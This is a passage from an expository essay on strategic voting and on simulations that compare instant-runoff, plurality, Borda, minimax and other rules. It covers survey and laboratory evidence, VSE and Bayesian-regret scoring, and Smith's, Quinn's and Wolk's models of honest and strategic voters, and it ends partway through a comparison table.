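*Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2025) uses surveys to test whether runoffs reduce strategic voting. The 2023 conference version covers 74,063 respondents in 51 presidential elections in 20 countries. Voters were no less likely to desert a favorite candidate who was unlikely to win in the first round of a runoff than in a plurality election, and if anything more likely. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, by Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters, examines Brazil's 2018 presidential election,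 which had 13 candidates in the first round. It also found that voters moved from weak candidates to strong ones at about the rate other researchers had found in single-round elections.

IRV voters may not desert their favorites as often as runoff voters, who have a better reason to do so. Only two candidates survive the first round of a runoff, so a vote for someone in fifth place does nothing to decide which two they are. Under IRV, the same ballot would pass to another candidate in time to affect who reaches the final.

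Still, people may desert their favorites even without a good reason. Bouton, Gallego and colleagues (2019), in *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, compared plurality and runoff elections in which a majority had to choose between two acceptable candidates to defeat a third. Participants concentrated their votes on a few candidates to a similar degree under both rules. This held even when sincere voting was an equilibrium in the runoff but not under plurality, so that no runoff voter could gain by being the only one to vote insincerely. If people bring the same habit to IRV, some will rank another candidate first even when it would be safe to put their true favorite there.

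Voters seem much less willing to support a weak opponent, a strategy called push-over. Some commentators claimed that it occurred in France's 2002 presidential election. *Majority runoff elections* (2015) reports that Blais looked for push-over in two survey-based studies and found other kinds of strategic voting but no push-over.

### Advice from parties and candidates

Voters can follow a party's ranking instead of working out their own. In elections to Australia's House of Representatives, voters must rank every candidate, and parties hand out how-to-vote cards that show a complete ranking. A card puts the party's own candidate first and often reflects a deal with another party about the order of the rest.

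A voter with no opinion about the minor candidates can copy the order on a party's how-to-vote card without misrepresenting her preferences. If she prefers one of them to another but copies the opposite order, her ballot is insincere, though she may be copying only because she trusts the party or wants to save time. In either case, her lower rankings may reflect the party's preferences more than her own. The usual card cannot produce a compromise or a push-over, because it leaves the voter's favorite in first place. To arrange a push-over, a party would have to publicly ask some of its supporters to rank an opponent first.

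American candidates sometimes endorse each other. In New York's Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025, Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander each asked their supporters to rank the other second, and Mamdani won. This was coordination, but it did not require anyone to vote insincerely. A second choice cannot hurt a first choice under IRV, so a supporter who liked both candidates had no reason to refuse. Lander supporters who preferred Andrew Cuomo to Mamdani would have been voting insincerely if they followed the advice, but their ballots would look the same as those of supporters who sincerely ranked Mamdani second.

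Candidates seldom have a reason to ask their supporters to help a rival. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) uses the ballots from 54 New York elections to find the best strategy for each losing campaign. In 43 of the elections, these strategies involved only winning more support for the candidate's own side. In the other 11, at least one candidate would have done best by helping a rival to change who was eliminated. The campaign would have needed to know this before the vote, whereas the researchers worked it out from the ballots afterwards.

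Candidates can also tell their supporters to rank nobody else. Bruce Poliquin, a Republican running for Congress in Maine in 2022, suggested that voters either rank only him or put him in every position. An IRV count treats these two ballots alike, since an eliminated candidate cannot receive the vote again. FairVote's *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots* reports that nearly one in four of his supporters responded by ranking him more than once. This is good evidence that voters follow a candidate's advice, but the ballots contain no false order of preference. The advice also could not have helped Poliquin, because his supporters' later choices would have counted only after his elimination.

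Some voters rank only a few candidates for reasons other than strategy. Otis and Zawora found in *Rate of “Bullet Voting” Depends on Candidate Strength* that supporters of front-runners tend to rank fewer candidates, probably because they expect their first choice to reach the final round. A researcher who treated every short ballot as strategic would therefore probably overcount strategic voters.

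### Is the reformers' promise true?

In *Sincere, Strategic, or Something Else?* (2024), Simmons and Waterbury used a survey experiment about a US Senate election to compare how people decided whom to support under plurality and ranked-choice voting. Ranking appeared to reduce strategic voting, as reformers would hope, but it also appeared to reduce sincere voting. More people were unsure how to decide, and their choices seemed to be neither sincere nor strategic.

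The evidence therefore supports reformers' claim that IRV discourages strategic voting better than their claim that it makes voters sincere. This also matters for simulations. If many people swap their top two candidates out of habit, a simulation with sincere voters will get some IRV results wrong even in elections where nobody could gain from strategy. The laboratory evidence is too artificial to show how many real voters do this, and a survey about one Senate race is too narrow.

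Honest ranking works better as advice than as a description of how people vote. In Dellis and Kröger's six IRV situations, participants earned an average of $23.21 on their first attempts, about a dollar less than the $24.27 they could have expected from always ranking the candidates in their true order. Finding the best ballot in every situation would have raised their expected earnings to $25.94, which is $1.67 more than honest ranking. Always swapping the top two candidates would have done slightly better than honest ranking, at $24.58, but only because the researchers had chosen three situations out of six in which swapping was a good idea.

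## What do simulations with sincere voters measure?

In a simulation, researchers set the voters' preferences, which they would have to infer from real ballots. They can then check whether the winner is the candidate the electorate as a whole liked best, and they can count the same preferences under any number of voting rules. But they also have to decide how the simulated voters fill in their ballots, and the simplest choice is to make them all sincere.

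### From invented voters to a score

Most simulations follow the same steps:

1. The program generates voters and candidates, for example by placing them at random points in a space of opinions.
2. It assigns each voter a utility for each candidate. In a spatial model, utility usually falls with distance.
3. It turns each voter's utilities into a ballot.
4. It counts the ballots under each rule and finds the winners.
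5. It scores each winner, using the preferences from the second step.
6. It repeats all this thousands of times with new voters, and usually new candidates, and averages the results.

Suppose a voter stands at 4 on a line and the candidates stand at 1, 6 and 10. The distances are 3, 2 and 6, so the utilities might be −3, −2 and −6. A sincere ballot ranks the candidate at 6 first, the one at 1 second and the one at 10 last.

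The assumption of sincerity enters at the third step, which turns voters' utilities into rankings. *Election Simulator 3000*, the guide to the open-source library elsim, labels this step "strategy", but the only function it lists for it produces honest rankings. A program with strategic voters would replace that function and could leave the rest unchanged. *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023) adds a simulated opinion poll before the third step. Each electorate then votes once naively and once with the poll in mind, and the simulation scores both results.

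*In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier 2010) separates three parts of a simulated election: the voters' preferences, the voting rule and the voters' behavior. A rule's score depends on all three, so a bad score may come from a flaw in the rule or from a simulated electorate that is unusually unfavorable to it.

### Where the voters come from

In the simplest model, impartial culture, each voter ranks the candidates purely at random. Head-to-head contests are then so close that they can easily form a cycle, which leaves no Condorcet winner.

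With three candidates, we can work out how often this happens. Consider one voter's random ranking. If A is first or last, A's contests with B and C go the same way on this ballot, and if A is in the middle they go opposite ways. The first case has probability 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the correlation between the two contests is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a very large electorate, A's two margins are approximately normal with the same correlation, and the probability that A wins both is

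1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

B and C have the same chance, and only one candidate can be the Condorcet winner, so about 91% of elections have one. With more candidates, a Condorcet winner has to beat more opponents in these nearly even contests, so the share falls.

Spatial models produce far fewer cycles. On a line, the candidate closest to the median voter beats every rival. In two or more dimensions, the candidate nearest the center beats every rival if voters are distributed symmetrically around that center, as in a normal distribution. The boundary between two candidates' supporters runs halfway between them, so the candidate nearer the center has the center on their side, along with more than half of the voters. Cycles can arise only because a finite number of voters is never distributed perfectly symmetrically.

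Laslier's simulations with 11 voters show how much the model matters. The table gives the percentage of elections with a Condorcet winner.

| Voter model | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 92.0 | 74.6 | 44.5 |
| Two dimensions, uniform over a rectangle | 98.9 | 96.6 | 83.3 |
| One dimension | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The spatial model gets closer to the symmetric ideal as the number of voters grows. With 50 candidates in four dimensions, Laslier found a Condorcet winner in 46% of elections with five voters and 91% of those with 99 voters.

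Wolk and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that impartial culture produces too many cycles and normal spatial models too few, so they use a clustered model intended to fall between the two. Voters join clusters one at a time, and each new voter is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one but may also start a new cluster. Each cluster has its own average position and spread. The program also sorts issues into groups and clusters the voters separately for each group, so two voters can be in the same cluster on taxes but different clusters on immigration. Such an electorate can be lopsided, which makes cycles possible even when it is large. For example, three equal clusters can form a cycle just as three voters can.

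Wolk and colleagues expect this model to produce cycles at a realistic rate. That is plausible, but the model can generate many kinds of electorate, so its realism depends on the settings.

### Three ways to score a winner

Condorcet efficiency is the percentage of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that candidate. Minimax scores 100% by definition if voters are sincere. IRV would score 50% on the two invented electorates, because it elects the Condorcet winner only in the second. The measure ignores elections without a Condorcet winner, and it counts all failures equally, no matter how bad the elected candidate is.

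The other two measures use utilities. Bayesian regret is the average amount by which the winner's utility falls short of the best candidate's. Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) puts the result on a scale where electing the best candidate scores 100% and choosing a winner at random scores 0% on average. For a single election,

VSE = (winner's utility − average candidate's utility) / (best candidate's utility − average candidate's utility).

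Suppose every voter in the first electorate gets a utility of 1 if her first choice wins, 0.5 if her second choice wins and 0 if her third choice wins. The totals are 45 for L, 62.5 for C and 42.5 for R, with an average of 50. Sincere IRV elects L and scores (45 − 50)/(62.5 − 50) = −40%, which is worse than picking the winner at random. Minimax elects C and scores 100%. In the second electorate the totals are 54 for A, 63 for B and 33 for C. Both rules elect B and score 100%.

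Published VSE scores come from averaging the utilities over many elections and then dividing. If these two electorates made up a whole simulation, IRV's winners would total 8 points above average (−5 + 13), and the best candidates 25.5 points above (12.5 + 13). IRV's VSE would be 8/25.5, or 31%. Averaging the two elections' separate scores, −40% and 100%, would give 30%. The difference is small here, but dividing at the end gives more weight to elections in which the choice of winner matters a lot.

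Regret expresses the same result in different units. IRV's regret is 17.5 points in the first electorate and zero in the second, for a total of 17.5. A random winner's regret would average 12.5 and 13 points, for a total of 25.5. One minus 17.5/25.5 is again 31%.

These scores depend heavily on the utilities. With values of 1, 0.5 and 0, a candidate's total is half their Borda score, so the Borda count always elects the candidate with the highest total. If a second choice is worth only 0.2, the totals in the first electorate become 41.4 for L, 40 for C and 38.6 for R. L is then the best candidate, so IRV scores 100% and minimax scores 0%, although no voter has changed her ranking. C overtakes L only when a second choice is worth more than about 0.22. This won't persuade someone who thinks C should win because majorities prefer C to each rival, since VSE measures total utility.

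The score also depends on how utilities are scaled. In the late 1970s Robert Weber introduced "effectiveness", which has the same formula as VSE. If utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the electorate is very large, then with *m* candidates and sincere voters, plurality scores √(3*m*)/(*m* + 1) and Borda scores √(*m*/(*m* + 1)). With ten candidates, that is 50% for plurality and 95% for Borda. With two, both score only 82%, because a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones. If we stretch each voter's utilities so that her favorite is worth 1 and her least favorite 0, everyone cares equally in a two-candidate race and the score rises to 100%.

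### Merrill's comparison

Many later studies follow the design of *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984). Weber had already introduced the utility score, and John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen had simulated spatial elections in 1978. Merrill compared seven rules on both Condorcet efficiency and utility. He varied the number of voters, candidates and dimensions, the correlation between opinions on different issues, and how spread out the candidates were compared with the voters.

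Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints results from Merrill's 1988 book, *Making Multicandidate Elections More Democratic*, which grew out of this work. The table shows percentages for five-candidate elections with sincere voters. "Random" means impartial culture. The spatial elections have two correlated dimensions, and the candidates are either as spread out as the voters ("wide") or half as spread out ("narrow"). The utility score is equivalent to VSE.

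| Rule | Condorcet efficiency: random | Wide | Narrow | Utility: random | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60 | 57 | 21 | 70 | 64 | −1 |
| Runoff | 82 | 80 | 31 | 81 | 86 | 28 |
| IRV | 88 | 78 | 34 | 82 | 88 | 40 |
| Approval | 67 | 74 | 73 | 90 | 96 | 96 |
| Borda | 85 | 86 | 84 | 95 | 98 | 97 |
| Coombs | 90 | 97 | 90 | 87 | 96 | 92 |
| Black | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 96 |

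The table does not include minimax, but in the spatial elections it should perform about as well as Black's method. The two methods can elect different candidates only when there is no Condorcet winner, which happened in at most 2% of those elections.

IRV's results vary the most. In the table, it beats Borda on Condorcet efficiency in the random elections, trails it in the wide ones and drops sharply in the narrow ones. The table leaves out the case with wide candidates and four uncorrelated dimensions, where IRV reaches 97% and Borda 92%. With five candidates and only honest ballots, IRV's Condorcet efficiency thus ranges from 34% to 97%, so a single figure for its quality mostly reflects the choice of voter model.

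IRV does poorly in the narrow elections because of the center squeeze. Suppose voters are normally distributed on a line and three candidates stand at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations from the middle. The central candidate is nearest to everyone between −0.5 and 0.5, or 38% of voters, and the other two get 31% each. If the outer candidates move in to −0.5 and 0.5, the central candidate keeps only the voters between −0.25 and 0.25, about 20%, and is eliminated first, despite being able to beat either rival one-on-one by 60% to 40%. The outer candidates gain by becoming more moderate because they still get the votes of everyone farther out. *Election Simulation Survey* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which the Condorcet winner has fewer first choices than two rivals, so IRV and plurality pick a different winner from all the other methods it considers.

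Chamberlin and Cohen found the same weakness. In their simulations with 1,000 voters and four closely clustered candidates, the Condorcet winner was the candidate nearest the center of the electorate 87% of the time. IRV elected the most central candidate only 33% of the time, though it elected the most distant one just 5% of the time, compared with 38% for plurality.

In Merrill's wide elections, the candidate with the highest utility was the Condorcet winner only 83% of the time. Yet Black's method, which always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, scored 97% on utility. So when the two candidates differ, the Condorcet winner is usually nearly as high in utility.

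A rerun of Merrill's simulations in elsim's *Examples* gives IRV a Condorcet efficiency of 79% in the wide elections and 36% in the narrow ones, close to the original 78% and 34%. Some utility scores differ more. For example, plurality's is 72% instead of 64% in the wide elections. In the rerun, IRV's Condorcet efficiency falls from 94% with three candidates to 65% with seven in the wide elections, and from 72% to 20% in the narrow ones. Borda's falls less, from 91% to 85% in the wide elections and from 89% to 81% in the narrow ones.

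### Yee's diagrams

An average doesn't show which candidates a rule favors. Ka-Ping Yee introduced a way to draw this in 2006, and *Yee Pictures illustrating voting method behavior* (Smith 2007) describes it. The candidates are fixed points on a plane. A program centers a bell-shaped distribution of voters on each point of the plane in turn, simulates an election and colors the point to match the winner. The picture shows who would win wherever public opinion was centered.

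Because the cloud is symmetric, the candidate nearest its center is both the Condorcet winner and the candidate with the smallest average distance from the voters. In the ideal picture, every point therefore has the color of the nearest candidate, and the regions have straight borders. A rule that elects Condorcet winners reproduces this picture, apart from some noise at the borders.

Under IRV, a candidate with close rivals on both sides can lose most of their region. The three candidates at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 are an extreme case. In the ideal picture, the middle candidate wins whenever opinion is centered between −0.25 and 0.25, but under IRV they never win. They survive the first count only when opinion is so far to one side that the rival on that side already has a majority.

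Under IRV, the region of opinion centers where a candidate wins can also break into pieces. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Comparing Voting Systems for a Normal Distribution of Voters*, a one-dimensional version, includes a case in which candidate A wins until the center of opinion moves closer to A, and then B wins. This is a monotonicity failure across a whole electorate. All voters rank the candidates honestly before and after the shift.

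The diagrams have strongly impressed reformers. Wolk and colleagues use them to argue that Condorcet methods and STAR, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff, are more accurate than IRV. Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for some of the methods they compare. The diagrams don't depend on that affiliation, since anyone can redraw them, as the website *Elections On The Plane* did independently. A more serious limitation is the symmetric cloud, which practically guarantees a Condorcet winner. The diagrams therefore can't show how a Condorcet method handles a cycle, and they leave out polarized electorates with two or more camps.

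### Is a sincere result a best case?

People who simulate elections usually say that they assume voters are honest. The website *Simulation Of Elections* reports that rated voting does best "when voters cast honest and accurate votes", and its to-do list includes elections in which different voters use different strategies. A recent program also includes an interpretation of the assumption.

*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) compares nine standard systems and one hypothetical one in eight electorates, from consensual to sharply polarized. Voters and candidates have positions on a square with sides of length 1, and every voter ranks the candidates by distance. The main score is the distance between the result and the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. In the polarized electorate, 55% of voters cluster around one point and 45% around another,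 with a centrist candidate between them. Plurality, the runoff and IRV elect the larger cluster's candidate, who is 0.232 from the median, while the best standard system gets within 0.028.

Mukherjee drew new voters 200 times for each electorate, and the order of the systems never changed. The candidates' positions stayed fixed, so the test shows only that the order didn't depend on the particular sample of voters. In another electorate, IRV came within 0.013 of the median and beat the hypothetical system, which Mukherjee attributes to a coincidence in the candidates' positions.

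In the discussion of limitations, Mukherjee notes that real voters are sometimes strategic and concludes that the results "reflect a best-case version of each system". Voters are sometimes strategic, but the conclusion follows only if insincere ballots make results worse.

Simulations with sincere voters can establish a good deal without that premise. If IRV eliminates the most popular compromise candidate when every ballot is accurate, the fault lies in how the rule uses the rankings, not in strategic voting or confusing ballots. Because the simulated voters behave the same way under every rule, a difference in scores between two ranked rules comes from the counting alone. The rules might, however, give real voters different reasons to be insincere.

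A rule can still score higher with strategic ballots than with sincere ones. Under every rule discussed here, the best candidate wins if everyone ranks that candidate first, so the highest possible score is always 100%. Sincere voting reaches that score only when it elects the best candidate. In the first electorate, IRV scores −40% with sincere ballots and 100% if six of R's supporters compromise.

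Simulations in which every voter is sincere can't test a more charitable reading, that sincerity is the best behavior we could realistically hope for, because that depends on which insincere ballots people cast and how those ballots affect the result. When Wolk and colleagues let their simulated voters respond to polls, VSE rose under every method where responding was in the voters' interest.

The claim does hold in any election where sincere ballots already elect the best candidate, as they do under minimax in both invented electorates. Strategic voting can then only lower the score or leave it unchanged. If a rule's sincere score is high, strategic voting can raise it only a little but can lower it a lot. There is more room for improvement under a rule that often fails to elect the best candidate.

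## What happens to the scores when simulated voters are strategic?

Strategic voting can raise or lower a rule's score, as the two invented electorates show. In the first, IRV's voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) rises from −40% to 100% when R's supporters compromise. In the second, it falls from 100% to 31% when a push-over succeeds, and to −131% when a push-over elects C by mistake.

Burying does similar damage under minimax. In the second electorate, it lowers the score from 100% to 31%, or to −131% if B's supporters retaliate and C wins. In the first electorate, burying C backfires on L's supporters. It elects R and lowers the score to −60%.

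Now suppose that in each electorate a group that could gain by voting strategically does so, while everyone else votes sincerely. The table shows each rule's combined score for the two electorates.

| Rule | Everyone sincere | Successful strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 100% | 65% |
| Borda | 100% | 65% |
| IRV | 31% | 65% |
| Plurality | −4% | 22% or 100% |

Minimax and Borda lose their whole lead over IRV. Plurality either stays in last place or rises to first, depending on which voters organize in the first electorate. The 61 voters who prefer C to L could elect C, but the 49 who prefer R to L could elect R instead. Which of these shifts is typical depends on how often each kind of electorate arises and on how a simulation's strategic voters choose their ballots.

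### Arbitrary front-runners

The best-known strategic results come from *Range voting* (Smith, 2000), which compared 31 voting systems, counting honest and strategic versions separately. The simulated elections had 5 to 200 voters and two to five candidates. Strategic voters believed that a poll had named two front-runners, which the program picked without using anyone's utilities. Under IRV and the Condorcet rule, each strategic voter ranked her preferred front-runner first and the other last, with the remaining candidates in honest order between them.

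Smith reported the results as Bayesian regret. Shentrup, in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, converted some of them to the scale that VSE uses. The table shows results for five-candidate elections under two of the voter models. One gives each voter independent random utilities, and the other bases utilities partly on two political issues. The Condorcet rule is closely related to minimax.

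| Rule | Random utilities: honest | Strategic | Two issues: honest | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 91% | 53% | 90% | 52% |
| Condorcet | 85% | 43% | 85% | 41% |
| IRV | 78% | 39% | 76% | 39% |
| Plurality | 68% | 39% | 62% | 39% |

IRV and plurality have exactly the same strategic scores, and Smith proved why. If every voter ranks one of the two front-runners first, the other candidates get no first-choice votes. IRV eliminates them all, and the majority's preferred front-runner wins, as under plurality. A Condorcet rule elects the same candidate, who is ranked first on more than half of the ballots and so beats every other candidate head-to-head. The Condorcet scores in the table are slightly higher only because ties are common in such small electorates.

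The strategic score of 39% is therefore the score of a majority vote between two candidates picked at random. Smith included that procedure as a separate system, and in the random-utility elections its regret was 0.91523, compared with 0.91522 for strategic IRV.

We can also calculate the figure directly. In a large electorate with random utilities, the candidates' total utilities are approximately normally distributed. On average, the best of five candidates is 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and the better of two is 0.564 above it. By Weber's formula, a majority vote between two candidates achieves 82% of the 0.564 gain, so the score is 0.82 × 0.564/1.163, or about 40%. Most of the loss occurs before anyone votes, because two random front-runners include the best of the five candidates only 40% of the time.

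Strategy lowered the scores in these simulations because sincere voting did better in their electorates than a vote between two random candidates. Where sincere voting does worse than that, the same strategy raises the score. In Merrill's simulations with narrowly spread candidates, sincere plurality scored −1%. Majorities there nearly always prefer the better of two candidates, so a vote between a random pair would score well above zero. The simulations in which scores fell still did a lot to spread the idea that strategic voting makes every rule worse. *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*, on Smith's website, quotes William Poundstone's book *Gaming the Vote*: "Every system produced less regret when the voters were honest." The Center for Election Science's *Research Hub* uses a chart from the same book to argue for range voting over IRV.

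The invented electorates also show both effects. If each pair of candidates is equally likely to be the front-runners, each of the four rules in the first table gets a combined score of 65%. This is higher than before for IRV and plurality, and lower for minimax and Borda.

Borda's lead among strategic voters does not come from a fair comparison either, because voters under Borda followed a different strategy. They ranked one front-runner first and the other last, and moved each of the other candidates toward the top or bottom of the remaining places, depending on how much they liked that candidate. Candidates other than the two front-runners could therefore still win.

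Smith also tested voters who were mistaken about their own interests. In one version, the program added large random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, to the utilities that voters acted on. With five candidates and 200 voters, honest IRV then scored about 22% and honest Borda about 25%. Errors of this size lowered the scores more than the front-runner strategy did with well-informed voters. A sincere score therefore assumes that voters know what they want and vote honestly.

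Smith campaigns for range voting, which had the lowest regret in every scenario, whether voters were honest or strategic. Anyone can check the proof that IRV and plurality elect the same candidate when voters are strategic, so the advocacy does not undermine it. The weak point is the assumption that voters' preferences have no bearing on which candidates are front-runners.

### Front-runners from a poll

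Jameson Quinn, a statistician who was then vice chair of the Center for Election Science, criticized that assumption in 2017. Quinn's own simulation, which the center published, used separate models for how voters feel, what they know and how they act. Voters learned about the candidates from a simulated news report. Quinn explained in an online discussion, *Simplified VSE graph* (2017), that the program took the results of an honest election and added random noise as large as the typical difference between candidates. The two reported front-runners were usually the right ones.

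Approval voting did much better with strategic voters than with honest ones. Quinn wrote that reformers had long believed "strategy could only make things worse, but it turns out that's not true."

Smith replied that front-runner status is often arbitrary. A candidate may get it from fame, early money or a party nomination, and keep it because voters don't want to waste their votes. Smith also pointed out that the two methods become identical as the noise in Quinn's polls increases, and agreed that some intermediate level of noise must be more realistic than pure chance. An intermediate level seems right, because polls late in a campaign reflect what voters want, but fame and money help decide which candidates voters take seriously.

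Equal Vote's *Election Accuracy* reports the scores from Quinn's 2017 simulation as ranges across different mixtures of honest and strategic voters. IRV scored between 80% and 91%, and plurality between 71% and 86%. The page wrongly describes these scores as the percentage of elections in which the correct candidate won. They are voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) scores, and a rule that often elects the second-best candidate can have a high VSE if that candidate is nearly as good as the best.

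When every voter was strategic, plurality did substantially better than IRV. Quinn attributed this to the strategy programmed for IRV, which assumed that nobody else was strategic. If several candidates could beat the sincere IRV winner, and everyone used this strategy, the least popular of them would win. Quinn thought ordinary voters would never come up with it. The result is therefore a poor guide to how strategic voters would affect IRV, but it shows how much damage a strategy can do when its users don't expect others to use it too.

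In *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, a discussion Spenser Kearns started in 2017, Quinn listed other differences from Smith's program. Quinn's electorates had no Condorcet winner about 2% of the time, a rate Quinn considered realistic, and some elections had strategic voters on only one side.

### Voters who respond to a poll once

Quinn's work led to a more developed simulation by Wolk and colleagues, which uses clustered electorates. Before each election, the program runs an approval poll. Voters approve of any candidate who is at least 70% of the way from an average candidate to their favorite. The program then adds an error with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the results and estimates each candidate's chance of winning.

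A viability-aware voter uses these chances when filling in the ballot. She first works out the utility she expects from the election, by multiplying each candidate's utility by their chance of winning and adding up the results. Each candidate then gets a score:

score = chance of winning × (candidate's utility − expected utility).

Under plurality, a strategic voter votes for the candidate with the highest score. Under minimax, she ranks the candidates by score. Under IRV, she ranks the candidates with positive scores by score and the rest below them in her honest order.

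For example, suppose a voter values R at 1, C at 0.7, L at 0.2 and D at 0, and their chances of winning are 9%, 40%, 50% and 1%. Her expected utility is 0.47. C's score is 0.40 × 0.23 = 0.092, and R's is 0.09 × 0.53 = 0.048. L's score is −0.135, and D's is −0.005. Under plurality she votes for C. Under IRV she ranks C > R > L > D, compromising by putting C above her favorite, R. Under minimax she ranks C > R > D > L, so she makes the same compromise and also buries L below D, whom she likes even less.

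Wolk and colleagues simulated 10,000 electorates with six candidates each. Minimax and STAR, their preferred scoring method, had the highest VSE. Viability-aware voting raised VSE under every method where it benefited the voters who used it, including plurality. In a plurality race, for example, a poll helps moderate voters unite behind one of three similar candidates instead of splitting their votes.

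Under IRV and minimax, voters did better with honest ballots than with viability-aware ones, so the finding about higher scores does not cover these two rules. This does not prove that strategic voting is always pointless under them, because the simulated strategy was to favor candidates with a good chance of winning, which makes sense under plurality but often doesn't work under these rules. Under IRV, compromising helps only if there is a candidate who would win the final round but might not reach it. The simulated voters resemble the participants in Dellis and Kröger's experiment who moved their second choice to the top whether or not it helped.

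To measure the incentive for more carefully aimed tactics, Wolk and colleagues switched a faction's members to strategic ballots one at a time, starting with those who had the most to gain, until the winner changed. They calculated how much the voter who tipped the result gained or lost, as a share of the difference between her favorite and an average candidate. Elections in which the winner never changed counted as zero.

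The average incentive to abandon a favorite for a front-runner was 14% under plurality and 3% under IRV. Under minimax, all the strategies tested had negative incentives. This is compatible with Green-Armytage's finding that coalitions could often manipulate minimax, because a manipulation rate counts the elections where burying could work and leaves out those where it would backfire. The incentive measure includes both. In the second invented electorate, the voter who tips the result by burying B gains 100% because A replaces B, while in the first, the L supporter who tips the result by burying C loses 100% because R replaces C.

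The results were broadly similar when Wolk and colleagues changed the voter model, the number of candidates and the accuracy of the polls. They did not vary the important assumption that each strategic voter responds once to a poll of honest opinion, without seeing how the others have responded.

In 2020 Quinn joined the board of the Equal Vote Coalition, which Wolk directs and which promotes STAR. The researchers report that Quinn originally hoped to find support for a different family of methods. They also published their code. Their choice of strategies still affects how the rules compare, as it did in Smith's simulation.

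### Ballots that reflect how strongly voters feel

A sincere ranking does not show whether a voter's second choice is almost as good as her first or almost as bad as her last. Whether she votes strategically can depend on this, so strategic ballots may contain information that sincere ones leave out.

Aki Lehtinen simulated elections under the Borda count in a 2007 paper and under approval and plurality voting in 2008, with voters who maximized their expected utility. Strategic voting often raised total utility. Emery and Wilson's *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games* cites these papers as early examples of a growing body of research that finds benefits from strategic voting.

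The first invented electorate shows how this can happen under IRV. Suppose the polls imply that if R is level with C, R has a 63% chance of losing a final against L. R's supporters benefit from compromising if C is worth more than 0.37 to them, on a scale where R is worth 1 and L is worth 0. If a second choice is worth 0.6 to everyone, they compromise and C wins. If it is worth 0.2, they stay with R and L wins. Both times the winner has the highest total utility, because C's total overtakes L's when a second choice is worth more than about 0.22. With sincere ballots L would win both times, since the rankings are the same.

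The match isn't perfect. If a second choice is worth 0.3, C is the better candidate, but R's supporters don't value C enough to compromise and risk R losing. The mechanism depends on this risk, which keeps voters who care little for the alternative from compromising.

This also suggests an objection, because some strategies carry hardly any risk. Suppose A's supporters in the second electorate know every preference and are sure that everyone else will be sincere. Under minimax they can bury B with no risk of electing C. A supporter who values B at 0.9 still gains 0.1 by burying B, even though B has a higher total utility than A whenever a second choice is worth more than 0.32. She would cast the same ballot if she valued B at 0.1. Less certain voters might hesitate to bury a candidate they liked almost as much as their favorite, so better information could make the result worse here.

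Strategic voting may also benefit one side more than the other. If one side has better polls or more disciplined supporters, the result reflects those advantages as well as the strength of its preferences. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)* reports that range voting kept its lead over IRV and Condorcet rules in simulations with this kind of imbalance. But even when a rule does well on average, a majority can lose a particular election because its opponents were better organized.

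Finally, all this counts as a benefit only if total utility, not majority preference, is the right standard.

### Voters who anticipate one another

In the simulations by Smith and by Wolk and colleagues, strategic voters do not adjust to one another. An alternative is to look for an equilibrium, in which no voter wants to change her ballot given how the others are voting.

Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, compared three systems under sincere and strategic voting in small groups of well-informed voters. With sincere ballots, Borda was the most efficient, followed by approval voting and then plurality. With strategic ballots, plurality was the most efficient on one of two measures, followed by Borda and then approval. This is direct evidence that strategic voting can change a ranking of rules based on sincere voters. But Hayes also showed that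 sincere voting approaches an equilibrium as the electorate grows or as voters know less about one another, so the result may not apply to large public elections.

The equilibrium here is a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no single voter can gain by changing her ballot. This is a very weak condition in a large election. Emery and Wilson point out that under most rules, everyone could vote for the candidate they all like least, and no single voter could prevent that candidate from winning. A simulation that uses Nash equilibria therefore needs some way to choose among them, and the choice can determine the score.

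In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters can gain by changing their ballots together. If such an equilibrium exists under plurality, it elects the Condorcet winner. If another candidate were winning, the majority who prefer the Condorcet winner could switch together and elect the Condorcet winner instead. The same reasoning works for IRV and minimax, because a majority can also elect anyone it ranks first under those rules. At such an equilibrium, all three rules would elect the candidate with the highest total utility in both invented electorates and score 100%.

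The choice of rule doesn't affect the winner if voters coordinate perfectly, and hardly affects it if they all follow the same two arbitrary front-runners. The score is high in the first case and low in the second because of what voters believe about who can win. The choice of rule matters most between these extremes, when voters are partly informed and partly organized.

Emery and Wilson studied very cautious voters, who start out knowing nothing about the others' preferences. Each voter considers how much she might regret each ballot and discards those she might regret most. She then assumes everyone else has done the same and repeats the process. Under plurality, this always produces the same result as sincere voting. Under Borda with four candidates, the sincere winner still won 90% of elections with five voters and 99% with 30. The average loss of utility with five voters was 0.4% of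 the maximum possible, and when the winner changed, a majority often preferred the new one.

The method is less informative about IRV because IRV is not monotonic. In one example, nine voters all prefer A > B > C, but none of them can safely discard any of the six possible ballots. Each ballot, including the honest one, could be the worst choice in some situation. The method therefore can't rule out any candidate as the winner, even though all nine voters have the same favorite.

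The table compares the assumptions behind these simulations.

| Simulation | What strategic voters know | How they treat other voters | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Two front-runners chosen at random | Everyone follows the same pair | Lower under every rule |
| Quinn | A noisy report of an honest election | Under IRV, each assumes the others are honest | Higher for approval; IRV falls behind plurality |
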